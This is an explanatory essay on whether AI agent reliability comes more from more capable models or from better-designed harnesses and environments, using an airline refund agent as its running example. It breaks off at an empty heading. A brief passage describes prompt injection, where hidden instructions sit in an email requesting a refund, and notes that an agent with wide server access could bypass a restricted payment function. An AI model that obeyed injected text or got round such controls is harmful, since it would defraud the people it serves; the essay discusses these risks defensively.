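# More capable AI models or better-designed environments: which makes AI decisions reliable?

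## What is being compared, and what makes a decision reliable

Organisations now let AI systems make decisions that staff used to make, such as whether to refund a customer or release a code change. When those decisions are unreliable, there are two broad remedies. In general capability scaling, the developer improves the model across many tasks at once by using more computing power, data, training and reasoning time. Environment design keeps the same model but changes the information it receives, the actions it may take, the checks on its output, the workflow and the handover to people.

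Suppose an airline uses an AI customer-service agent to approve refunds, and the agent sometimes gets them wrong. The airline could pay for a stronger model and hope that it applies the fare rules more accurately. It could instead supply the current policy with every request, restrict refunds to the card that paid for the ticket, use ordinary code to compare the amount with the fare, and send anything above $500 to a supervisor. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) recounts a similar real case, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of ticket issue, even after the trip. The airline's policy excluded claims after travel, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages. A stronger model might have avoided the mistake, but so might the same model with the bereavement policy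 in its input, or a chatbot that sent fare questions to the policy page.

### Model, harness, agent and environment

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The context can be text, images or video, but the function alone cannot look up a booking or move money. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that connects a model to tools, context and feedback so that it can act. Thoughtworks' *What is an AI agent harness?* lists the usual contents: instructions, tools, a record of progress, feedback such as test results, and limits on access, with human approval for some actions. An agent is a model running in a harness and taking several steps towards a goal. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of the shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness" to a series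 of articles in early 2026 from LangChain, a maker of agent software.

"Harness" also has older meanings. In SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, the harness is the program that runs and grades a system from outside. An agent harness operates during the task, and Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a four-part test for one. The system must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself, and manage what enters and leaves the model's context. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. This last condition matters most in the refund case, where a payment function that rejects refunds above $500 meets it but a sentence in the prompt forbidding them does not.

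Research papers often use "environment" in a narrower sense than "environment design" suggests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, give the harness six interfaces (observation, context, control, action, memory updates and governance) and treat the environment as the thing acted upon, such as repository files or application records. They place the environment and the criteria for success outside the harness. Environment design covers both sides of that line, since an airline can rewrite its refund policy or clean up its booking records as well as change its software. Its layers run from the model's input outwards:

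| Layer | What the designer decides | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the model receives, and in what form | The current fare rules and the customer's booking |
| Permitted actions | Which tools exist and which inputs they accept | Refunds go only to the original card |
| Checks | What must accept an output before it takes effect | Code compares the amount with the fare paid |
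| Workflow | The order of steps, and where the model has a choice | Identity first, then eligibility, then amount |
| Handover to people | When the agent stops and a person decides | Refunds above $500, and claims that fit no rule |
| Institution or physical setting | The rules, products or spaces around the task | A refund policy with fewer exceptions |

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects an output before it takes effect, whether it is a test, a rule, a program, another model or a person. Changes in the bottom row of the table can help a human clerk as much as a model. For example, an airline that cuts its fare exceptions from forty to four removes most of the opportunities for error. Similarly, a warehouse can simplify its robots' work by fencing off their floor to keep pedestrians out.

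*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these layers in almost exactly this job. The benchmark simulates a retailer and an airline, each with a database, tools, a written policy, a way to transfer the customer to a human, and a language model playing the customer. The tool code enforces some rules. For example, if the agent names a payment method missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy text. Baggage allowance, for instance, depends on membership tier and cabin, but the agent itself has to enter the number of bags to charge for. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy text, GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%.

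On those tasks the policy text and the better model were complements, meaning that having more of one raised the gain from the other. Had they been substitutes, having more of one would have lowered it. The retail tasks, whose rules are simpler and closer to common sense, did not show this pattern. Removing the policy there lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.4 points and GPT-3.5's by 5.5. The airline result also deserves less weight because a model that succeeds on a tenth of its tasks cannot fall much further, both models are long obsolete, and Rabanser and colleagues note that a later audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. It is best read as an illustration that the value of a change in the environment can depend on the model.

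### General-purpose harnesses and domain-specific environments

*Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares two general-purpose harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, with an in-house system at Volvo Group. It describes a general-purpose harness as a single generic loop with broad tools, in which the model decides what to do next. In a custom-built harness, the code fixes the steps, and the model makes decisions only at points the developers designed for it. Volvo's system, which tests the touchscreen software in vehicles, repeats a fixed cycle in which it captures the screen, prompts the model for exactly one action, checks that action against a schema and executes it.

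Designers build a domain-specific environment around the rules, data and checks of one field or task, and it does not need a custom loop. In the Volvo comparison, every harness used the same device tools, simplified screen description and helper agents for jobs such as scrolling through a list, all of which Volvo had built for its own testing. The general-purpose harnesses were therefore already using much domain-specific design. They matched the in-house system's success rate on Volvo's stepwise tests, with more variation between runs. This result is evidence about who should write the loop, but it does not show that the domain tools were unnecessary.

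Much of the published evidence about harnesses compares only general-purpose ones. Zhang and colleagues collected 52,168 agent runs, mainly by pairing four general-purpose harnesses with several models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three coding harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, across seven models. It reports that none consistently performs best and that their averages do not differ reliably. None of the three comes with an airline's fare rules or a ceiling on refunds, so the comparison does not show whether paying to add these would help.

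Gaps tend to be wider when one harness was written for the task. On the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a harness made for that test and 6.7% with the general-purpose AutoGPT, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026). *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites newer figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a harness written for software repair, and 34% with a generalist harness. Different teams with different budgets built these public harnesses, so the comparisons do not isolate which component mattered. Results from a benchmark-specific harness may also not carry over to a business process. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, warns that specialised harnesses can overfit to superficial features of a benchmark,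 and suggests a shared general base with adapters for each domain.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In engineering, reliability has long meant the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will meet or what conditions it will run under. That is true of an agent working on the open web. An airline's refund agent with a short list of permitted actions, a written policy and a known stream of requests fits the definition much better, even if its error rate has not changed. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, keeps "under stated conditions" in the definition and calls reliability "first and foremost, an architectural property",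 meaning that it depends chiefly on how components, interfaces and controls fit together.

As a working substitute, Rabanser and colleagues take four properties that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and score each from 0 to 1.

Consistency is whether the same task gives the same outcome on a second run. Their example is a refund agent that approves a request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, with the same policy in force each time. For outcomes the score is

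C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at task t. A task that always succeeds contributes 1, and so does a task that always fails; a coin-flip contributes 0. The refund request contributes 0.04, whether approval was the right answer or the wrong one. The full consistency score also includes how similar the agent's actions are from run to run, in kind and in order, and how steady its cost is.

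Robustness is accuracy under disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are rewordings of the request, changes in data formats and interfaces, and tool faults such as timeouts. If an agent correctly handles 80% of refund requests as first written and 72% after someone paraphrases them, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that states 70% confidence in every refund decision and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which decisions a supervisor should check. It scores 0.79. Another agent with the same success rate, but with 95% confidence in its correct decisions and 30% in its wrong ones, scores 0.97. A handover rule that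 uses the agent's own confidence depends on this dimension.

Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly as bounded harm when something goes wrong. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a rule violation times the average severity of violations. A language model rates each violation's severity as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). They keep this score out of their overall average because averages hide rare disasters, but the score has some of the same problem. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of runs, always with low severity, gets 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs, so an airline would want to see probability and severity separately.

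Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability is just capability under another name. They accept that a model that never errs is automatically consistent and can safely claim full confidence, but reply that no current model is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. In their measurements of 15 models, reliability improved much less than accuracy did. Their reply seems right, because two imperfect agents with the same average accuracy can differ in ways that matter a great deal to whoever deploys them.

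### The same average, two different agents

Yao and colleagues introduced a second measure of repeatability, pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Code-generation researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits work where a test can identify a successful attempt. But an AI handling a customer's refund request usually gets only one attempt. To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, Yao and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With three successes in five runs, three of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Nine of the ten pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 0.9.

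Suppose two agents each average 80% on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and never solves the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |

For Agent B, each task contributes (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 to consistency, and the chance of succeeding five times in a row on the same task is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For Agent A, each task contributes 1, and the agent succeeds on eight out of ten tasks every time, however often they are repeated.

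An airline would usually prefer Agent A, because its staff can find the two kinds of request that Agent A fails and send those to a person, whereas Agent B may fail on any request. But the airline would prefer Agent B if it had a checker that can identify a correct answer, because Agent B will almost certainly produce one within five tries and Agent A never will on those two kinds of request. So the ranking of two agents can depend on their environment.

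Real agents fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but on fewer than 25% in all eight runs (pass^8). If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time. Newer models show gaps too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54% of one group of 48 analytical tasks, and all three right on 31%. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates repeatability from average skill by dividing pass^k by the single-run success rate. Agent A scores 1 on this ratio, and Agent B scores about 0.41.

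Small samples make inconsistent agents score too high on the squared measure. Rabanser and colleagues run each task only five times, so the observed success rates differ from the true rates by chance, and this raises Agent B's expected consistency score from 0.36 to about 0.49.

### How errors compound over steps

Most agent tasks take several steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and all n steps must succeed, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task with a 95% success rate per step succeeds about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step task with a 99% success rate per step succeeds about 82% of the time. To finish twenty steps correctly 99% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.95% on each one.

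The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Neither assumption holds exactly. Failures often share a cause. An agent that has misread the refund policy, for example, may get every later step of that request wrong and then every step of the next request right. In the extreme case where all ten steps succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 95% of the time, as often as a single step. Recovery also raises the success rate, and how often agents recover varies with the harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that agents with more structured harnesses recovered more often from mid-run errors on the harder of two levels of general-assistant tasks. Khoee and colleagues, however, found that agents with general-purpose harnesses succeeded more often on open-ended tasks in phone apps, mainly because they recovered better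 from wrong actions. Some steps can't be undone, and a refund that has reached the customer's bank may be one of them.

Reliability can also be lower than the formula predicts, because p may fall as a run goes on. Yao and colleagues found that retail tasks needing more database changes were harder, which fits simple compounding, but their tasks are short. Long sessions can cause failures that don't occur in short ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's early Bing chatbot invented facts and became argumentative over long conversations in 2023. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length, which reduced n without requiring a new model.

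## The case for investing in more capable general models

Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing conversations also cut off the ones that were going well. A model that stayed accurate over a hundred exchanges would not have needed the limit. People who favour scaling general capability see most hand-built structure as a similar stopgap. They expect a later model to do the same job without it, and they cite the history of AI research.

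### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial, error and reward, wrote the best-known version of that history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a task, "and by a large margin".

Sutton's argument begins with the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, which favors programs that can use it. He names two methods that seem to scale without limit: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning. Building in human knowledge takes time away from both and tends to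 complicate programs in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

He supports this with four cases:

| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive, deep search, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, so that programs needed less search | Search at scale, with learning from self-play, some 20 years after chess |
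| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, and later deep learning |
| Computer vision | Hand-designed features, such as edges and cylinders | Neural networks with very little built-in structure |

Sutton sees the same sequence in each field. Built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off and the knowledge "even inhibits further progress". A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries, rather than what people have already discovered.

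Sutton's essay claims less about deployment than its admirers sometimes suggest. He grants that human knowledge "always helps in the short term", which matters to an airline that has to fix its refunds this quarter. He also accepts that building in human knowledge and relying on more computation "need not run counter to each other", although he thinks that in practice they do. The knowledge that lost out in his cases was built into the player. The 1997 chess program did not decide which moves were legal or who had won. Sutton does not discuss who may authorise a payment, or who bears the loss when a system gets one wrong.

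DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods "keeps winning" but asks for what range of problems this holds. Whether more computation helps a refund agent depends on why the agent fails. It may help an agent that misreads a fare rule, but it won't give an agent a rule that the airline changed this morning.

### Unforeseen cases and new fields

A refund workflow covers only the claims its designers imagined. Suppose a passenger booked through an agency, missed a connection because of a strike, and wants both the fare and the hotel bill refunded. Fixed code will either put the claim in the wrong category or pass it to a supervisor. A capable enough model could read the policy and work out how it applies, even though nobody had prepared for that combination. Sutton argues more generally that the world's complexity is "endless", so designers can never finish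 writing it in.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, gives a small example in a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis. He gave an early prototype one broad tool, the ability to run commands on his computer, and asked it what music he was listening to. The model wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player, although Cherny had built nothing for that request. An airline might not want the same inventiveness from an agent that can move money.

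An improvement to a general model can also benefit every field that uses it. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested two successive OpenAI models on eight sets of financial tasks. On identifying how two entities in a company filing were related, with no examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 21 out of 100 and GPT-4 scored 42. On conversational questions that required calculations from financial reports, accuracy rose from 60% to 76%. A bank using ChatGPT for both tasks could get both gains by switching to GPT-4.

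The same experiments provided an early test of specialised training. Bloomberg had built its own model for finance, BloombergGPT, with 50 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training data combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). A token is a word or part of a word. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reported that it performed best among the models of similar size in the comparison. Within months, Li and colleagues set its published scores beside those of GPT-4 and of small models that researchers had trained for a single task:

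| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational questions on financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

The first row gives accuracy and the others give F1 scores, which penalise both missed answers and false ones. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, with the widest gap on the one that needed the most reasoning. Specialised training had still helped, as BloombergGPT was 22 points ahead of BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, on the sentiment task. But general models improved so quickly that this advantage did not last. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain its lead, so the comparison can't separate the effect of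 general training from that of scale.

The last column shows that small models did best on headlines and names, so general models don't always perform best. However, the small models depended heavily on their training data. The name-finding model scored 82.7 after training on similar agreements, but a version trained on general text scored 17.2, far below GPT-4. A company whose documents rarely change might reasonably choose the small model.

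Training a specialised model is a different investment from environment design because it changes the model itself. BloombergGPT is therefore weak evidence against environment design, though it is sometimes cited as such. The BloombergGPT paper illustrates both investments. In one demonstration, the model turned a request for Apple's latest price and market value into a query in Bloomberg's own database language. The database and its language are part of the environment, and GPT-4 could use them too. GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT, which is a reason to be wary of training a rival general-purpose model for one industry, but not a reason to disconnect a model from live prices.

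### Medprompt and o1

Advocates of general models have a more direct precedent in medicine, where the same research group built an elaborate procedure around one model and then watched a later model overtake it. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, wanted to know whether GPT-4 could match models that developers had trained for medicine. Their procedure, Medprompt, worked as follows:

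1. GPT-4 answered a large set of practice questions and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers kept only the questions that it got right.
2. For each exam question, software found the five stored questions closest in meaning and put them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 then answered the exam question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time.
4. The most frequent answer became the final one.

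On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 81.4% to 90.2%. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5% using up to 44 model calls per question. The researchers set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end to check that they hadn't tailored Medprompt to the test, and accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than on the rest.

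One result already fitted Sutton's pattern. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, GPT-4 scored 83.8% using worked examples written by clinical experts and 86.9% using examples it had written itself.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, gave it the exam questions with a plain prompt, no examples and no voting:

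| Test | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | GPT-4o, plain prompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 79.1% | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| Clinical knowledge | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |

On MedQA, the error rate fell from 9.8% with Medprompt to 4.0% with o1-preview, which also cost less to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Across the nine tests, o1-preview beat the Medprompt scores on every test except clinical knowledge. The Japanese exam took place after o1-preview's knowledge cutoff, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score there.

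The researchers then tried Medprompt's components on o1-preview. Adding five worked examples, a kind of structure that had helped the weaker GPT-4, significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was no longer necessary because OpenAI had trained the model to do it. Voting still improved accuracy on every test.

Higher accuracy also cost more. On the whole MedQA set, GPT-4o scored about 88% with a few examples in the prompt, for roughly $5, and about 92% with Medprompt, for roughly $50. With five-way voting, o1-preview scored 96% for roughly $500. Medprompt was therefore still useful to an organisation that couldn't afford the best model.

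Medprompt's history is strong evidence that developers can build techniques for drawing out better reasoning into their models, but much weaker evidence about environments in general. Medprompt contained nothing specific to medicine, and it raised GPT-4's scores by about as much on exams in fields such as law and accounting. An exam question also supplies the facts needed to answer it, whereas a refund agent has to retrieve the customer's booking. Nori and colleagues themselves cautioned in 2023 that success on these exams did not demonstrate value in medical practice.

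### Why builders keep harnesses thin

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, generalises from this kind of episode. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, he says that "the ideal harness is no harness" and calls harnesses a crutch. He recalls that before reasoning models existed, engineers built complex systems that called GPT-4o many times to imitate reasoning. Reasoning models could then reason from a single question, and the extra structure often made their results worse. He expects much of what developers now build to be "washed away by scale". In *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for Stanford students, Brown (2026) credits AI's progress since 2019 primarily to scaling data and compute.

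Brown applied the same view to tests. While other developers were building harnesses to help models play Pokémon, he wanted to see how far OpenAI's o3 would get without one. It didn't get very far, and he thought that was fine. He preferred to make the model better at everything, so that its Pokémon score would rise too.

Cherny told the podcast that scaffolding might improve performance by 10–20%, depending on the field, but that the next model essentially wipes out the gain. He said no part of Claude Code was more than six months old because his team kept rewriting it. He recommends that users whose instruction files have grown too long delete them and add instructions back only when the model goes wrong. He expects users to need fewer instructions with each new model.

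Whether a structure is worth building depends partly on how long it will stay useful. Suppose a new model makes a structure redundant six months after an organisation starts building it. The organisation gets five months of use if the structure took one month to build, but only one month if it took five. Brown similarly advises developers to build a scaffold if it improves the product now, but not to spend six months on something they may throw away.

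Other companies report similar turnover. Schmid, in *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, notes that Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, refactored its harness five times in six months, and that LangChain rebuilt its research agent three times in a year. Vercel, a web-hosting company, removed 80% of its agent's tools and got faster responses with fewer steps. Schmid gives no success rates for these changes, so they are better evidence of how often builders rework harnesses than of how much reliability improved.

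Ramp, a financial-software company, has gone through the same cycle. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says in Anthropic's *Q&A* with Cherny that his engineers have removed scaffolding "over and over again" because "the model has just outgrown the harness". His colleague Austin Ray expects the structure that makes today's model work well to become technical debt, meaning old code that slows later work.

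The speed of recent progress makes waiting for better models more attractive than it used to be. When Anthropic first released Claude Code, in February 2025, it wrote perhaps 10% of Cherny's code. By June 2026, he no longer wrote code by hand, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny told Ramp's engineers that Claude Fable was the first model to pass all the tests he gives new models. In one project, it worked for days on the automated checks that Anthropic runs on new code and cut their median duration from about 18 minutes to 6. These are one engineer's accounts of his employer's product, and they come from coding, where tests give quick feedback. Cherny also used a harness feature that lets the model coordinate helper agents, so the model did not do all of this alone.

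Brown and Cherny both work for companies that sell models, which gives them a reason to tell customers to wait for the next one. Cherny's testimony deserves somewhat more weight because he also builds one of the most widely used harnesses. But both men are mostly describing structure that tells a model how to think or in what order to work. *The Answer to the Harness Question* (Miessler, 2026), a post that Miessler's AI assistant drafted from his argument, distinguishes such instructions from information about what the user wants. Miessler argues that the instructions lose value as models improve, but that a better model can do more with the information. Cherny's practice fits this distinction. His personal instruction file has two lines, but his team adds to the project's shared file several times a week.

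It is uncertain how soon the rest of the harness will become unnecessary. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that software developers discussed this question at a recent retreat, but he declines to predict an answer. For now, he finds that harnesses reduce token use and make weaker models useful. An organisation that has to run a small model on its own computers, for cost or confidentiality, may therefore get years of use from parts of a harness that a customer of the best models would soon discard.

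### Rare errors and accountability

The most serious objection to this case is that Sutton's examples are about average performance. A chess program can lose some games and still be the best in the world, and a speech recogniser can mishear a word without much harm. A refund agent that is right 99.9% of the time may still be unacceptable if its remaining errors include sending $50,000 to a fraudster.

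Ordinary tests reveal little about such errors. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/n. A model that answered all 1,273 MedQA questions correctly could therefore still have an error rate of 0.24%, or 240 wrong decisions in 100,000. To show that a serious error happens less than once in 10,000 decisions, an airline would need about 30,000 trials without one, on a realistic mix of requests. A new model may fail in different places, so the airline would have to repeat much of this testing after each upgrade. Nori and colleagues warn that the errors remaining in a more accurate model may be harder to detect, which can make them more dangerous.

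Advocates of scaling reasonably reply that hand-written rules catch only the errors somebody foresaw, and the worst error may be one that nobody did. Better models can also be more robust against rare failures such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, for example an email asking for a refund. Willison (2026) quotes Cherny's description of Claude Opus 5 as Anthropic's "least prompt injectable model yet". This is the developer's own claim, and Cherny also describes the model as "very hard" to attack, which means some attacks still work. But an airline that upgraded would get the improvement without anticipating each trick.

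The reply does not address accountability. Air Canada had to pay when its chatbot gave bad advice, and it would have had to pay however rarely the chatbot made mistakes. However accurate the model is, somebody must still decide which losses the organisation will accept and who can authorise an exception. A more accurate model also can't always reverse its own mistakes. Brown argues that a robot that breaks something can't undo the action, so it makes sense to simulate the movement first. He is also willing to give a model a tool for checking whether a chess move is legal.

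People who argue for thin harnesses still use limits of this kind themselves. Schmid tells developers to let the model make the plan, but also to add guardrails and verification. Fortune reports that at Anthropic, a team of Claude instances reviews new code and a human still approves it. Ramp's engineers keep removing scaffolding, but they give each agent read-only keys to company data and, in Sengottuvelu's words, "what it needs, but nothing more".

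## The case for investing in the deployment environment

An agent with read-only keys can't delete a customer's booking, however badly it reasons. An organisation can make changes like this itself, starting this week, but it can't control when a developer will release a better model or which errors that model will still make. The general idea that success depends on the fit between a system and its surroundings is much older than language models.

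### Where the idea comes from

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a steep slope at an angle, goes round a pebble and deals with each obstacle as it meets it. Its path looks complicated on paper, but Simon attributes most of the complication to the beach. He proposes that the ant is "quite simple" and makes the same claim about human thinking. He treats both claims as hypotheses to test by seeing how much behaviour a few simple properties can explain.

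Simon was explaining behaviour and did not recommend clearing the beach. But if pebbles cause the detours, removing them will straighten the path of any ant, even a clumsy one. The example also supports the case for more capable models, since an ant that can get round any obstacle doesn't need a clear beach. Simon himself describes the relation as symmetrical, in that an artefact works if its internal makeup suits its surroundings, or vice versa. For example, a clock can serve as a chronometer at sea if it withstands the ship's motion, but even a clock that doesn't can keep time on a mantelpiece.

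He also prefers to count a person's memory as part of the environment to which thinking adapts. On that view, an airline's fare rules are part of a refund agent's environment whether the model learned them in training or reads them in its prompt. The airline can correct the rules faster if they are in the prompt, which it can edit the same day.

In his 1996 article *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh lists three ways a creature can do better: adapt to its surroundings, move somewhere else, or change its surroundings. Changing the surroundings can help because no body suits every task. An animal built to run fast on flat ground will probably be slow on rocks, but if it can clear a path through them, its existing body becomes more useful.

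Kirsh represents a task as a graph. Each node is a situation in which the creature has a choice, each link is an action that leads to another situation, and certain nodes count as success. Performing the task means following a route from a starting node to one of the successful ones. The creature can then change the graph itself, or make the same graph easier to navigate. His categories fit the refund agent well:

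| Kirsh's kind of redesign | A version for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Remove starting points | Claims that involve a strike go straight to a person |
| Change the available actions | The payment tool can credit only the original card |
| Change what an action leads to | A refund waits for an hour, during which staff can cancel it |
| Add choice points | The agent can ask the customer for a missing document |
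| Make the task easier to think about | The booking, the fare rule and the amount appear side by side |

Kirsh calls the last of these improving "cognitive congeniality". The permitted moves stay the same, but finding the right one takes fewer mental operations. He also warns that a change can help with one task and cause harm elsewhere. A chimpanzee that leaves a nut-cracking stone in a handy place saves itself a search, but the stone may attract predators. Similarly, an airline could eliminate wrong refunds by refusing every claim, but it would soon lose customers.

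Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, sees the same strategy across society. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space within a robot's reach. A dishwasher comes with its own envelope, and manufacturers used to build envelopes for larger robots inside factories. In *Enveloping the World* (2013), Floridi argues that people are now reshaping the wider world to suit what machines can do. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his later work, he thinks AI succeeds by separating the ability to act from intelligence. A dishwasher, for example, gets plates as clean as a person would, but by a very different process and without understanding plates.

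Floridi describes a historical trend but doesn't measure how much reliability an envelope adds. His account does explain why a machine with modest abilities can be dependable, as when an operator confines driverless cars to streets it has mapped. For AI decisions, the environment adds reliability mostly through five mechanisms.

### Supplying the right information

A model can't apply a private rule it hasn't been given, which is why GPT-4o did much worse on τ-bench's airline tasks without the policy text. A stronger model can guess better at missing rules, but it can't reliably deduce an arbitrary one, such as whether an airline sets a limit at 60 or 90 days.

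Supplying everything at once doesn't work well either. Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI describes one attempt in a February 2026 post, also titled *Harness Engineering*. His team had spent five months building an internal software product with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under a rule that no one could write code by hand. At first the engineers put all their guidance into one large instruction file, which took up context the agent needed for the task and the code. The file marked so many things as important that the emphasis meant nothing. Its rules went out of date, and software could not easily check whether they were still true.

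The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that maps a structured set of documents. The agent reads this file first, then opens the documents it needs. Automated checks confirm that the documents are current and link to each other correctly, while another agent looks for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

Lopopolo also found that Codex could use the team's knowledge only if it was stored somewhere the agent could read. If the engineers settled a design question in Slack, the agent lacked that information, as would a recruit who joined three months later. An airline probably has the same problem with its refund rules. Supervisors may know that the company waives a certain fee for bereaved passengers, even though the written policy doesn't mention it. Finding and recording such unwritten rules is tedious, but a later model will need them as much as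 the current one does.

### Removing harmful or irrelevant actions

Suppose an agent sends 100 of every 100,000 refunds to the wrong card. A firm instruction in the prompt might reduce that to 10. A payment function that looks up the original card and doesn't let the agent name another reduces it to zero, as long as the function works.

The third figure also stays at zero when the airline changes models. The airline only has to test a few lines of ordinary code, instead of repeating thousands of trials after each upgrade to show that this error is still rare. I think this is the strongest argument for environment design, although it applies only to errors that somebody foresaw and to agents that have no other route to the same result. An agent that can run any command on the payment server might bypass the function.

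Developers of working agents use such limits widely. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or pilot use. One team's agent investigates software failures and writes reports for engineers, but it can't change the live system. Its tools also hide most of that system's details behind a simpler interface. Another team gives its agent only the permissions of the person using it. Others let the agent make changes in an isolated copy, where rule-based checks run before anything reaches the real system.

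Removing irrelevant actions also helps, because every extra tool is another chance to choose badly, even when none of the choices would do lasting damage. OpenAI's team applied this idea to the structure of its code. Each part of the product has a fixed series of layers, and code in one layer may depend only on certain others. Linters, which are programs that flag rule violations, reject anything else. Within those limits, the team leaves the implementation to Codex. For example, it requires Codex to check the format of incoming data but lets it choose the software library for doing so.

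Restrictions also prevent some correct actions. A payment tool that can credit only the original card is no use to a customer who has closed that account. The airline therefore needs somewhere to send such cases, or its safest rule will keep blocking refunds that customers are owed.

### Checking and retrying

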